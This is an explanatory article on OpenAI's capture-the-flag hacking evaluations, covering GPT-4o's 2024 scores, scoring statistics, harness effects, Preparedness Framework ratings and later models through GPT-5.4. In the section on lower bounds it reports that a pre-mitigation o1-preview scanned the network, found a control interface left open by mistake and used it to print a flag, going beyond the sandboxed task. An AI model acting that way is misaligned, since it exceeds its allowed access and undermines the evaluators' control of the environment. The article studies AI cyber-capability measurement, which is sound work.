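# GPT-4o's capture-the-flag results: what OpenAI's 2024 hacking test showed

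## What did OpenAI test, and how did GPT-4o score?

GPT-4o is an AI model that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released in 2024 to handle text, images, audio and video in a single system. OpenAI published the results of a hacking test in the *GPT-4o System Card*, dated 8 August 2024, which describes the model's abilities, limits and safety tests. With ten attempts at each task, GPT-4o solved 19% of the high-school challenges, 0% of the collegiate ones and 1% of the professional ones. OpenAI rated the model's cybersecurity risk Low, the lowest of four levels. The system card is mostly about voice, and the hacking test takes up two paragraphs and a chart.

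### Capture-the-flag challenges

A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a hacking exercise in which the solver must find a hidden string, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system. For example, an organiser might build a website for an imaginary library, where members log in to see their loans and the flag is on the administrator's page. The site checks passwords properly, but it chooses which page to show from a number in the web address, without checking that the number belongs to the person who logged in. A solver who notices this can change the number to open the administrator's page and copy the flag as proof of having exploited the flaw.

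Many challenges combine several flaws. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a public set of CTF tasks from Stanford University, describes one with two flaws. The solver finds a username and password left in the site's files, then bypasses a one-time-password check through a bug in how the code compares values.

OpenAI's test had 172 tasks in four categories, which the 2024 card names without defining. A year later OpenAI described much the same categories for a different, later set of tasks, in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025):

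- Web application exploitation: the flag sits on a machine that runs vulnerable web software, and the solver must attack that software over the network to reach it.
- Reverse engineering: the solver receives a program and must take it apart to find the weakness that gives up the flag.
- Remote exploitation (in 2025, "binary and network exploitation"): a vulnerable program is running, and the solver must find inputs that break it and expose the flag.
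- Cryptography: the solver receives an encrypted flag, or faces a remote system that protects the flag with cryptography, and must find a way through.

OpenAI groups its challenges by the skill they need into three tiers, high-school, collegiate and professional. For the later task set, an in-house security expert assigned the tiers by hand. OpenAI also required that every collegiate and professional task in that set, and most of the high-school ones, take at least two linked exploitation steps and not be solvable by copying a textbook solution. It is unknown whether the 172 tasks used in 2024 met the same standard.

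### How the test ran

For each task, OpenAI gave GPT-4o a machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with many security tools. The machine was headless, meaning it had no graphical interface, so the model worked only by issuing commands and reading text. Software called a harness runs each command the model writes and returns the output before the model writes the next one. If a script crashes, the harness returns the error message, and the model can correct the script and run it again.

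GPT-4o had up to 30 of these rounds in each attempt, called a rollout. It made ten rollouts at each of 172 tasks, or 1,720 in all.

OpenAI counted a task as solved when the model found the flag, and reported only that outcome. Partial progress earned no credit, so a model that found the library site's flaw but then mistyped the address would score the same as one that never looked for the flaw. Zhang and colleagues added intermediate questions to their own tasks, such as which file contains the bug, to also measure how far a model got.

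OpenAI described several ways GPT-4o failed. The model often started with a reasonable strategy and could fix mistakes in its own code, but it often failed to switch strategies when the first one didn't work. On some tasks it missed the key insight, and on others it carried out a workable plan badly. It also printed large files to the screen, which filled its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. This last problem was partly due to the harness, which could have prevented it by cutting off long outputs. OpenAI did not report how often each failure occurred.

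### What ten attempts do to a score

Researchers call the measure behind these figures pass@k: the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. GPT-4o's 19%, 0% and 1% are therefore pass@10 scores. If a model has probability p of solving a task on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent, it fails all k of them with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is then

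1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has a 40% chance of solving it within ten attempts and a 46% chance within twelve. This difference matters for comparisons over time, because OpenAI was reporting pass@12 (success within twelve attempts) by 2025. More attempts can raise a score substantially without any change in the model. The web edition of OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o scored 63% with one attempt and 95% with a hundred on a different test, the company's coding interview for research staff.

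By the same formula, a score of 19% in ten attempts would mean a success rate of about 2% per attempt if every high-school task had been equally hard for GPT-4o. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the model more plausibly solved a few of them fairly often and most of them never. OpenAI didn't publish the single-attempt rates needed to check this.

There is a statistical trap here as well. Nobody knows the true p, and it is tempting to put the measured success rate in its place. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that this gives a biased answer. Their remedy is to run n attempts, where n is at least k, count the c successes, and work out how many of the possible selections of k attempts contain at least one success:

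1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For a task with one success in 16 attempts and k set to 12, the estimator gives 75%, because a random choice of 12 of the 16 attempts includes the successful one three times in four. The shortcut, with p set to 1/16, gives only 54%. When n and k are both ten, the estimator gives a task 100% if any attempt succeeded and 0% otherwise. OpenAI mentions only ten attempts per task, so its percentages are presumably averages of these scores. Chen and colleagues caution that scoring tasks this way can have high variance, so the figures may be less reliable.

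Crediting a model with its best attempt out of ten is fairer for hacking than for single code suggestions. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k assumes an oracle that can pick the right answer out of k attempts. A programmer who wants only one suggestion has no such oracle, so pass@k overstates how well the model would do for them. In a capture-the-flag challenge, finding the flag confirms that an attempt worked, and a real intruder can usually tell when a break-in has succeeded.

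### The Low rating

OpenAI ran the test under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for rating a model's dangerous capabilities and deciding what each rating requires. *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023), the version that applied in August 2024, covered four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, the ability to act and acquire resources without human direction. Each category had four ratings, from Low to Critical.

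OpenAI planned to rate every model twice, once without safety training (pre-mitigation) and once with the safety training it has at release (post-mitigation). The post-mitigation rating determined what the company could do with the model. If the pre-mitigation rating was High or above, OpenAI also had to tighten security to stop anyone from stealing the model.

In the cybersecurity definitions, an exploit is a working method of abusing a flaw in software, and a zero-day exploit abuses a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. A hardened target is a system with strong defences.

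| Rating | Meaning for cybersecurity | What OpenAI could do with a model at this post-mitigation rating |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Helps attackers, if at all, only with work other than programming, such as translation or data analysis, and cannot meaningfully carry out parts of an attack | Release it and develop it further |
| Medium | Makes attackers much more productive at key tasks, for example by more than halving the time they take | Release it and develop it further |
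| High | With tools but no human help, finds high-value exploits against hardened targets and shows that they work, or carries out a whole operation from a detailed plan | Develop it further, but not release it |
| Critical | With tools but no human help, builds zero-day exploits of every severity across all software, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a broad goal | Neither, apart from work to make it safer |

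OpenAI called these thresholds speculative and expected to refine them. It has since dropped the Low and Medium levels and removed persuasion from the framework, as it announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

A CTF score does not correspond directly to any row of the table. Medium concerns how fast human attackers work with the model's help, whereas GPT-4o worked through the challenges alone. The Low definition depends on how "meaningfully" is interpreted. A model that solves a fifth of the high-school challenges can exploit some flaws, so someone had to judge that this fell short of carrying out part of a real attack.

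OpenAI's Preparedness team ran the evaluations behind that judgement and reported to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff from across the company appointed by OpenAI's leadership. The group made a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive named, then made the decision, which the board of directors could reverse. Under OpenAI's rules, the leadership could also decide without the group.

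The group recommended rating GPT-4o Low before mitigations in every category except persuasion, where it recommended borderline Medium. OpenAI said the model rated Low on cybersecurity because it did not advance the exploitation of real-world vulnerabilities enough to reach the Medium threshold.

GPT-4o's overall rating was still Medium, because a model's overall rating was the highest of its four category ratings. The Medium came from a study of political opinion, not from the hacking test. In that study, GPT-4o's articles and chatbots were no more persuasive than professional writing in aggregate, but did better in three of twelve comparisons. Only a rating of High or above would have blocked release, so the choice between Low and Medium on cybersecurity did not affect whether OpenAI could release GPT-4o.

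### What OpenAI left out

The card does not list the 172 tasks. OpenAI wrote that they came from hacking competitions but did not name the competitions or give their dates. Zhang and colleagues noted that the tasks were not open-source, so other researchers could not easily run the same test.

There is also no human baseline. "Professional" describes the kind of skill a task demands, but a professional might need ten minutes or a full day to solve it. Zhang and colleagues addressed this in their own benchmark by recording how long the first human team took to solve each challenge in competition. Across their 40 tasks, all at professional level, those times ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. A 1% score on the quickest of these tasks would be a much worse result than 1% on the slowest.

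OpenAI did not publish the CTF score that would have meant a Medium rating. It reported registering its thresholds in advance for persuasion, but the cybersecurity section has no such statement. The 2023 framework includes a mock scorecard with four sample cybersecurity tests, but every pass mark in it is a placeholder such as "X%". One of the sample tests is a hacking contest in which human participants use ChatGPT. That contest would have come closer to the Medium definition than the CTF challenges, since it measured people's results with the model's help. OpenAI reported no such test for GPT-4o, and the CTF challenges are the only evidence in the card's cybersecurity section.

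The number of tasks in each tier is also missing. There were 172 tasks in total, so a professional score that rounds to 1% means GPT-4o solved either one of at least 67 professional tasks or two of at least 134.

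## How much weight can the 19%, 0% and 1% bear?

### How few tasks lie behind the scores

OpenAI did not publish margins of error for GPT-4o's scores or the number of tasks in each tier, so nobody outside the company can calculate the margins exactly. The percentages do set some limits. The calculations here are based on those percentages and are not OpenAI's.

OpenAI's whole test had 172 tasks, so the professional score of 1% can represent only one or two solved tasks. If GPT-4o solved only one, failing it would have made the score in that tier 0% too.

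A score of 0% doesn't prove a complete lack of ability either. Suppose OpenAI's collegiate tasks were a random sample from a large pool of similar challenges, and GPT-4o could solve a share r of that pool within ten attempts at each. The chance that it would solve none of n sampled tasks is (1 − r)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on r:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 20 collegiate tasks, the true rate could be as high as 14%. With 40, it could be as high as 7%. The collegiate tier had at most 89 tasks, because a professional score of 1% requires at least 67 tasks and a high-school score of 19% requires at least 16 (three solved out of 16). Even with 89 tasks, the true rate could be as high as about 3%.

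The 19% is also imprecise. If it represents three successes in 16 tasks, it would fit a true rate from 4% to 46%. If the high-school tier had 100 tasks, close to the most the total allows, 19 successes would fit a rate from 12% to 28%. OpenAI chose its tasks rather than drawing them at random, so these ranges cover only luck in which tasks the test included, not flaws in the test.

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), which covers a web research tool, gives 95% confidence intervals for single-attempt scores. OpenAI computed them by resampling the model's attempts at each task while keeping the set of tasks fixed. It warned that this method can understate uncertainty when there are very few tasks, especially if the model almost always fails or almost always succeeds. GPT-4o's collegiate result would be an extreme case, because all its attempts failed. Every resample would contain only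 failures, so the interval would run from 0% to 0%.

### Why the professional score was higher than the collegiate one

GPT-4o did better on professional tasks than on collegiate ones, which seems odd, and OpenAI didn't explain it in the model's system card. A month later, the same pattern appeared in o1-preview and o1-mini, two newer models that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI (2024) gave reasons for it in those models' system card. These reasons may not fully apply to GPT-4o, because they concern the newer models' results on a set OpenAI described only as "over a hundred" challenges in five categories.

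One reason GPT-4o scored 1% on the professional challenges and 0% on the collegiate ones was that the professional set was much larger and more varied. A larger set makes a score of exactly zero less likely, even though it doesn't raise the expected percentage. A model that could solve 1% of the challenges in each tier would have an 82% chance of scoring zero on 20 collegiate tasks, but only a 37% chance on 100 professional ones. The gap between 0% and 1% is therefore no evidence that the professional tasks were easier.

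OpenAI also found that most of the solutions were shortcuts the contest organisers had not foreseen. In one challenge, the organisers intended solvers to use an advanced form of reflection, a way for a Python program to inspect its own workings, but the model got the flag with a simple technique. Public solution guides show only the advanced method, so the model is unlikely to have copied its answer from them.

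If GPT-4o achieved its one or two professional successes by an easier, unintended route, they would not demonstrate professional-level skill, because the tier label describes the difficulty of the intended route. They would still be real hacking successes, since an intruder has no reason to prefer the harder route.

In the same card, OpenAI wrote that it did not use the high-school tier in any risk evaluation, and that it had waived its requirement of non-trivial exploitation for these tasks. If OpenAI already excluded the tier when it rated GPT-4o, the 19% played no part in the Low rating. The rating would then have rested on the 0% and the 1%, which together represent one or two solved tasks.

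### One model measured twice

The best evidence of how much these scores depend on the test comes from o1-preview, because OpenAI reported its results twice. In September 2024, the company published scores for a near-final version and the final one. In December, the card for the full o1 model (OpenAI, 2024) included new scores for o1-preview.

| Tier | Near-final version, September 2024 | Final version, September 2024 | o1-preview, December 2024 |
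|---|---|---|---|
| High-school | 26.7% | 43.0% | 50% |
| Collegiate | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Professional | 2.5% | 7.3% | 16% |

The two September columns differ because the model changed. The final version scored about the same as the version without safety training, so the near-final version had scored lower than the underlying model could. OpenAI did not say why. It also did not state which version of GPT-4o took the hacking test.

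The December figures are harder to explain. OpenAI wrote that they differed "slightly" from the earlier ones because of "updated evaluation methodology", although the score on collegiate tasks had risen from 0% to 25%. It did not say what it had updated. It gave the model 12 attempts at each task and up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt both times, so something else must have changed, such as the tasks, the harness or the scoring.

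Luck is an unlikely explanation. A model that could solve a quarter of all collegiate challenges would have a 0.3% chance of solving none of 20 and a 6% chance of solving none of 10. Unless the collegiate tier was very small, something about the September test kept o1-preview from solving tasks it could solve under the December method.

OpenAI published GPT-4o's results a month before the September ones, and it had given GPT-4o fewer attempts and half as many rounds, so the method may also partly explain its 0%. But adding 25 points to GPT-4o's score would be wrong, because o1-preview was the stronger model and some of the tasks it solved in December may have been too hard for GPT-4o. The safest reading of the 0% is that GPT-4o solved no collegiate tasks in that setup.

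GPT-4o's Low rating looks more reliable than its scores, because the model could have scored far better and kept the same rating. In December, OpenAI still rated o1-preview Low, though it scored 25% on collegiate tasks and 16% on professional ones.

### Lower bounds

In December 2024, OpenAI wrote that its evaluations "should still be seen as a lower bound for potential risks", because more prompting, further training, longer attempts or different software around the model could bring out abilities that did not appear in the tests. Two months later, it said that better elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance, could substantially raise the CTF results specifically.

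OpenAI also said that its published scores for GPT-4o and o1 came from slightly older sets of challenges and might be underestimates. It had since fixed startup problems and other bugs in fewer than 10% of the challenges. The fixes affect only the results for o3-mini and later models, so they cannot explain o1-preview's higher scores in December.

In September, OpenAI described a real case of a broken challenge, in which the target machine failed to start. The version of o1-preview without safety training searched the network, found a control interface that OpenAI had left open by mistake, and used it to launch a new copy of the target with a command that printed the flag. A less resourceful model would probably have failed, and the fault in the test would have shown up in its score as a lack of skill.

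A lower bound can show that a model has crossed a danger threshold, but not that it is still below it. A Low rating places the model below the Medium threshold, so it also requires a judgement that better elicitation would not have brought it up to that threshold. OpenAI said it had tried a variety of methods to bring out GPT-4o's abilities, "including custom training where relevant", but didn't say which it used for hacking.

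Some errors push scores up instead. One is contamination, where a model scores higher because it has seen or looked up the solutions. OpenAI took its challenges from past competitions, so GPT-4o may have seen some of the solutions in training.

### What other researchers found

Outside researchers have tested GPT-4o on public challenges, where it scored much higher than in OpenAI's test. Zhang and colleagues used professional tasks. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), from Palisade Research, used high-school tasks. *Autonomous Penetration Testing* (Bakker and Hastings, 2025) used a game for beginners. The table gives results for GPT-4o working without hints or help from another model.

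| Test | Tasks | Attempts per task | Rounds per attempt | Solved by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, professional tier | Number not published | 10 | 30 | 1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 40 professional | 1 | 15 | 5 (12.5%) |
| OpenAI, high-school tier | Number not published | 10 | 30 | 19% |
| Turtayev and colleagues, basic harness | 85 high-school | 10 | 10 | 43 (51%) |
| Turtayev and colleagues, improved harness | 85 high-school | 5 | 30 | 78 (92%) |
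| Bakker and Hastings | 25 beginner | Not stated | No fixed limit | 18 (72%) |

#### Professional tasks

Zhang and colleagues published the first version of Cybench in August 2024, the same month as OpenAI's report. GPT-4o solved five of the benchmark's 40 professional tasks (12.5%), with one attempt at each and half the rounds that OpenAI allowed. More attempts and rounds should raise a score, which makes OpenAI's 1% more puzzling.

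The most likely explanation is that Cybench contains more easy tasks. Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes. Of the 17 tasks in the detailed results, GPT-4o solved three of the seven that humans had solved within 11 minutes and none of the other ten. If OpenAI's professional tier had few such quick tasks, a score near 1% would be consistent with Zhang and colleagues' results. OpenAI published no solve times, so outsiders can't check how many it had.

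Hints made some difference. When Zhang and colleagues guided GPT-4o through those 17 tasks with intermediate questions, it solved five, or 29.4%. That result should be compared with the three it solved unaided on the same tasks, rather than with its 12.5% on all 40. One of the extra successes was the one-time-password challenge, which had taken the first human team 52 minutes.

The results also depended on the harness. In a later version of the study, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o three attempts at each task in four setups. It solved 17.5% of the tasks when the harness prompted it to reflect and plan before each command, 12.5% when it output only commands, and 10% with a more flexible terminal. The flexible terminal helped Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so no single setup was best for every model. With one attempt per task, o1-preview solved four of the 40 tasks and GPT-4o solved five,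 although o1-preview had done much better than GPT-4o in OpenAI's own tests.

#### High-school tasks

The study by Turtayev and colleagues is the closest outside comparison for the 19%. They used InterCode-CTF, a public set of 100 challenges from picoCTF, a practice platform for high-school students, and removed 15 that could not work in their setup. Their basic harness allowed ten rounds, showed the model only its last five commands and results, and cut each result to 500 characters. GPT-4o solved 26 of the remaining 85 challenges when given one attempt at each and 43 when given ten.

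That is much higher than 19%, with the same number of attempts and a third of the rounds. The harness looks more restrictive than OpenAI's, so easier tasks are again the most likely reason for the gap. Zhang and colleagues report that InterCode's creators needed an average of only 3.5 minutes per task.

The researchers then improved the harness but kept the tasks the same. They let the model see its full history, raised the limit on each result to 3,500 characters, installed tools it had tried to use, and made it return commands in a fixed format. They also used a method called ReAct, in which the model writes down a thought about what it has seen and then chooses its next command. With these changes and up to 30 rounds, GPT-4o solved 78 of the 85 tasks in five attempts.

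The study's headline result of 95%, or 81 tasks solved, comes from a setup in which o1-preview wrote a plan partway through each attempt and GPT-4o did the rest. When GPT-4o also wrote the plan, the total was 79, so using the stronger o1-preview added only two tasks.

The rise from 43 to 78 solved tasks is the clearest evidence that a weak harness can hide what GPT-4o could do. The fixes were ordinary. In the 95% setup, removing the fixed command format reduced the number of solved tasks by eight, the largest drop from any harness change the researchers tried. Such failures reflect how a model communicates with its tools rather than how much it knows about hacking.

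Contamination may have raised these scores. Turtayev and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes produced flags belonging to other tasks, so they asked it to submit flags without solving anything. It got nine right, though seven of those tasks took only one or two rounds and may have been easy. Excluding all nine, GPT-4o still solved at least 69 of the remaining 76. GPT-4o could also have memorised solution steps, which this check would not catch. But it had the same training in both harnesses, so contamination alone does not explain the improvement between them well.

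The Palisade study gives good reason to think the 19% was too low as a measure of GPT-4o's best performance, but it gives little evidence about the 0% and the 1% because it did not test collegiate or professional challenges. Turtayev and colleagues therefore overstate their disagreement with OpenAI when they conclude that their results contradict earlier work suggesting that leading models "cannot do cybersecurity", and cite GPT-4o's system card as an example. OpenAI had also reported that GPT-4o could solve some high-school challenges.

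#### Beginner tasks

Bakker and Hastings connected GPT-4o to Bandit, an online game that teaches newcomers to use Linux and basic security tools. Their program sent the model the instructions for a level, ran the one command it returned, and sent back the output, repeating this until the password for the next level appeared. GPT-4o solved 18 of the 25 levels that this setup could handle. It solved two more after the researchers told it which file to look for, bringing the total to the 80% the study reports.

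Many of these levels require much less than a typical CTF challenge. Early ones involve opening a file with an awkward name or decoding text, and GPT-4o often needed only one command. The high score is therefore compatible with a low score on OpenAI's test.

The five failures had mixed causes. The program opened a new session for every command, so GPT-4o could not move to another folder and stay there. It therefore failed a level that involved unpacking a repeatedly compressed file, although its commands resembled the right solution. On another level, GPT-4o scanned for open services and then kept trying to connect to the first wrong one. A better connection might not have fixed that mistake, which resembles the failure to change strategy that OpenAI reported.

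#### The effect of a little more computing

Improving a harness does not always require a skilled engineer. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an openly available model. They found that an attacker with eight hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI, could raise the model's InterCode-CTF score by more than 40% relative to its starting level, without outside help or a stronger model. A relative gain of 40% would raise a score of 50% to 70% but leave a score of 0% unchanged, so the result cannot be used to estimate what GPT-4o might have managed on OpenAI's collegiate tasks, where it scored 0%.

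## How did later models score?

In August 2024, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o had solved 1% of its professional challenges. By April 2025, the company's best model solved 59%. The table shows the scores OpenAI published for models released after o1-preview, up to July 2025, when it replaced the challenges. o3-mini and o4-mini are smaller and faster than o1 and o3. Deep research, OpenAI's web research tool, runs on an early version of o3.

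| Model | Date | Attempts per task | High-school | Collegiate | Professional | Cybersecurity rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 12 | 46% | 13% | 13% | Low |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 12 | 61% | 21% | 21% | Low |
| Deep research, no browsing | February 2025 | 12 | 82% | 55% | 47% | Medium |
| Deep research, browsing | February 2025 | 12 | 92% | 91% | 70% | Medium |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 12 | 53% | 16% | 2% | Low |
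| o4-mini | April 2025 | 12 | 80% | 55% | 41% | Below High |
| o3 | April 2025 | 12 | 89% | 68% | 59% | Below High |

Scores rose unevenly. o1 scored lower in every tier than o1-preview, the earlier version it replaced. OpenAI attributed most of the gap to o1-preview being better at following instructions.

OpenAI wrote that deep research scored "nearly 3x higher than o1" on collegiate challenges even without browsing, but 55% is more than four times o1's 13%. OpenAI may have named the wrong model, since 55% is 2.6 times o3-mini's 21%. A later revision of the scores is a less likely explanation, because the PDF and OpenAI's web edition carry the same date, 25 February 2025.

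### Better models or an easier test?

OpenAI attributes much of the improvement to training its models to reason, which taught o1 and its successors to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. o1 still sometimes stuck with its first strategy when it didn't work, as GPT-4o often had.

OpenAI had not trained GPT-4.5, its largest language model, to reason in this way. GPT-4.5 solved 2% of the professional challenges, close to GPT-4o's 1%, while deep research solved 47% without browsing. OpenAI tested GPT-4.5 and deep research in the same month and described the same procedure for both, so if changes to the test had made the professional tier much easier, GPT-4.5 should have benefited too.

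The reason for the improvement over GPT-4o is less clear in the lower tiers. GPT-4.5 scored 53% on high-school challenges and 16% on collegiate ones, slightly better than o1 on both, so reasoning can't explain all of the improvement. GPT-4.5 may have had more knowledge, or the test may have become easier.

OpenAI also attributed o3 and o4-mini's results to better tool use and the ability to make good use of long rollouts. In a separate test on a simulated network, some older models struggled with tool use as basic as properly reading the solution code OpenAI had given them.

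The test itself also changed after GPT-4o. The number of attempts went from ten to 12, which matters less than it might seem. For a task with success rate p per attempt, the two extra attempts raise the chance of success by

(1 − p)^10 − (1 − p)^12

This peaks at 6.7 percentage points, when p is about 9%, so the change can add at most about 7 points to a model's expected score in any tier.

In February 2025, OpenAI began to describe making 16 rollouts per task and recording pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts", a phrase it did not explain. If it picked the 12 most successful rollouts, a task solved once in 16 would count as fully solved, whereas the estimator from Chen and colleagues would score it 75%. The result would then be pass@16, which can exceed pass@12 by up to about 11 points.

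OpenAI doubled the limit on tool use from 30 rounds per attempt for GPT-4o to 60 for o1 and o3-mini. It published no model's scores at both limits, so the effect of this change is harder to bound. The repairs to broken challenges, which first affected the o3-mini results (OpenAI, 2025), could add at most 10 points to a score across all challenges, though a small tier could gain more if it contained many of the repaired challenges.

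None of these changes comes close to explaining the professional scores. GPT-4.5 scored 2% and o3 scored 59% two months later under the same published procedure, so most of that difference must come from the models.

### Looking up the answers

Browsing raised deep research's professional score from 47% to 70% and its collegiate score from 55% to 91%. Much of this gain came from finding the answers online, because OpenAI used public challenges and contest participants often publish write-ups of how they solved them.

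OpenAI found many rollouts in which the model came across crucial steps, or the flag itself, in a write-up of the challenge it was working on. Other cases were harder to classify. The model sometimes found a partial write-up or a challenge's source code without looking for a solution. It also sometimes looked for a solution but found only write-ups of different challenges, and OpenAI did not consider those cases contamination.

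To measure the effect, OpenAI removed the rollouts in which the model had found hints or solutions and recalculated the scores. It used single-attempt scores because some challenges no longer had 12 usable rollouts.

| Tier | Browsing, all rollouts | Browsing, contaminated rollouts removed |
|---|---|---|
| High-school | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| Collegiate | 56.8% | 39% |
| Professional | 29.6% | 17.7% |

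Removing rollouts may make the corrected score too low, because the model might have solved some of those challenges without the hint. But OpenAI had also run the model with browsing switched off, which avoids this problem, and those scores matched the corrected ones within the margin of error. OpenAI concluded that browsing may not have meaningfully improved the model's hacking ability.

Allowing 12 attempts instead of one more than doubled deep research's scores on the professional challenges. With browsing, it solved 29.6% per attempt and 70% within 12 attempts. Without browsing, it solved roughly 18% per attempt and 47% within 12.

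OpenAI published only results without browsing for o3 and o4-mini, so these models could not have looked up solutions during the test. However, contamination from training data may still affect every score in the first table.

### A harder set of challenges

Scores after July 2025 are not comparable with the earlier ones. OpenAI reports 27% for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model released that November. GPT-5 was not a much weaker hacker than o3, the model before it, even though o3 scored 59% on professional challenges.

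According to the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), OpenAI reworked its challenges in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a model that can carry out tasks on a computer. It added challenges from more recent contests, balanced the types of challenge across the tiers, and removed tasks that were trivial or did not test meaningful skills. Removing trivial tasks takes away the easiest points, and solutions to newer challenges have had less time to end up in a model's training data.

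GPT-5's results support this explanation. OpenAI found that GPT-5 performed about as well as o3 on the challenges, and that o3 had the highest professional score of the models it compared. o3's score on the new set must therefore have been fairly close to GPT-5's and far below the 59% it achieved on the old set. o3 was the same model in both cases, so the fall reflects harder challenges.

OpenAI attributed the rise from 27% to 76% largely to compaction, which lets a model continue a task across several context windows by condensing its earlier work. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the first model OpenAI had trained to do this. OpenAI listed no change to the challenges between August and November, and it still measured pass@12 from 16 rollouts.

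Compaction addresses a problem that GPT-4o had in 2024, when it printed large files and used up its context window. Hacking often means trying many approaches, and the commands can produce long logs. OpenAI allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to ten context windows, so it could continue after the first one filled up. OpenAI did not publish the model's score with only one window, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the 49-point gain depended on the extra windows.

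Irregular, an AI security company formerly called Pattern Labs, ran its own hacking challenges on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max without making full use of compaction, and found the model no better than GPT-5. This suggests that compaction may have contributed a lot to the model's scores in OpenAI's tests.

| Irregular's challenges | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Medium | 11 of 17 | 9 of 17 |
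| Hard | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which recommends the ratings, considered the issue. It advised the company, among other things, to make its cybersecurity tests harder and to keep ensuring that outside testers could bring out a model's full abilities.

A month later, Irregular tested GPT-5.2-Codex, the next coding model, with compaction on and up to 1,000 turns per challenge, compared with 50 for GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reports average success rates of 80% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities and 79% on simulated network attacks. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max averaged 41% and 37%, even though its average included easy challenges and GPT-5.2-Codex faced only medium and hard ones. Because both the model and the setup changed, these results don't show how much compaction helped either. On OpenAI's own professional challenges, GPT-5.2-Codex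 was the strongest model up to that point.

### GPT-5 against human teams

OpenAI published no human score to compare with the 27%, so it is hard to judge how poor that result is. Palisade Research, which ran the high-school tests of GPT-4o, made such a comparison for GPT-5 by entering it in competitions designed for people. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that the model finished 25th in one of the year's hardest events, ahead of 93% of the human competitors.

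OpenAI's test measures the share of challenges a model solves, while a competition ranks each entrant against the others. A model can fail most of the challenges and still place well if nearly everyone else fails them too, so GPT-5's 27% score is compatible with its 25th-place finish.

GPT-5 finished 25th, ahead of 93% of entrants, which implies a field of roughly 350. The entrants were probably teams rather than individuals, since Reworr and colleagues identify those on either side of GPT-5 as teams. The team ranked third in the world finished 24th, and the team ranked seventh finished 26th. These results suggest that GPT-5 can compete with very good teams, but also that one event is a noisy measure of skill, since the third-ranked team would normally expect to finish well above 24th. The researchers entered GPT-5 in more than one competition, and the headline result comes from only one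 of them.

### From Medium to Critical

Deep research was the first model that OpenAI rated Medium for cybersecurity. OpenAI said its scores met the "medium indicator threshold", which prompts the Safety Advisory Group to look more closely before deciding on a rating. OpenAI didn't publish the threshold. Among the models rated Low, the highest collegiate score was o1-preview's 25% and the highest professional score was o3-mini's 21%. Deep research met the threshold without browsing, scoring 55% and 47%. If OpenAI set one threshold for each tier and kept it fixed, the collegiate threshold was between 25% and 55% and the professional threshold between 21% and 47%. GPT-4o scored far below both, at 0% and 1%.

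The Medium rating lasted less than two months because OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and kept only the High and Critical levels. The company now tracks biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. o3 and o4-mini were the first models released under the new rules. OpenAI judged both to be below High, so they fall in the same broad group as GPT-4o, even though o3 solved 59% of the professional challenges.

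The revision also ended the ban on releasing models rated High. OpenAI can now release them with safeguards, and did so with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it treated as High for biological and chemical risk.

In cybersecurity, a model now counts as High if it removes existing bottlenecks to carrying out cyberattacks at scale. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. OpenAI studied past incidents that had caused severe harm in either way and found that each had required three skills. By November 2025 it had matched a test to each one:

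- Finding advanced exploits: the professional CTF challenges.
- Carrying out a whole attack in pursuit of a goal: a cyber range, a simulated network on which the model must complete an attack of many steps.
- Working consistently, so that an attacker can scale up the damage or avoid detection: CVE-Bench, a public set of real vulnerabilities in web applications, on which OpenAI counts single-attempt success.

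OpenAI said that a model had to excel on all three tests to rate High, and that even this would not be sufficient, so a CTF score alone could no longer earn the rating. In November, OpenAI said that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell short of its High threshold on both the CTF challenges and CVE-Bench. In December, it also rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High, but this time it cited a lack of consistency rather than a low CTF score. The model may have reached the CTF threshold, although OpenAI did not say so.

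Two months later, OpenAI treated a model as High for cybersecurity for the first time. It did so as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026). GPT-5.4, released in March, was the first general-purpose model it treated this way, and OpenAI still reported CTF and CVE-Bench results for it. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 rated high cybersecurity threat after capture the flag tests* (2026) gives the model's professional CTF score as 88%, but this figure is second-hand and comes from a minor news site, so it should be treated with caution.

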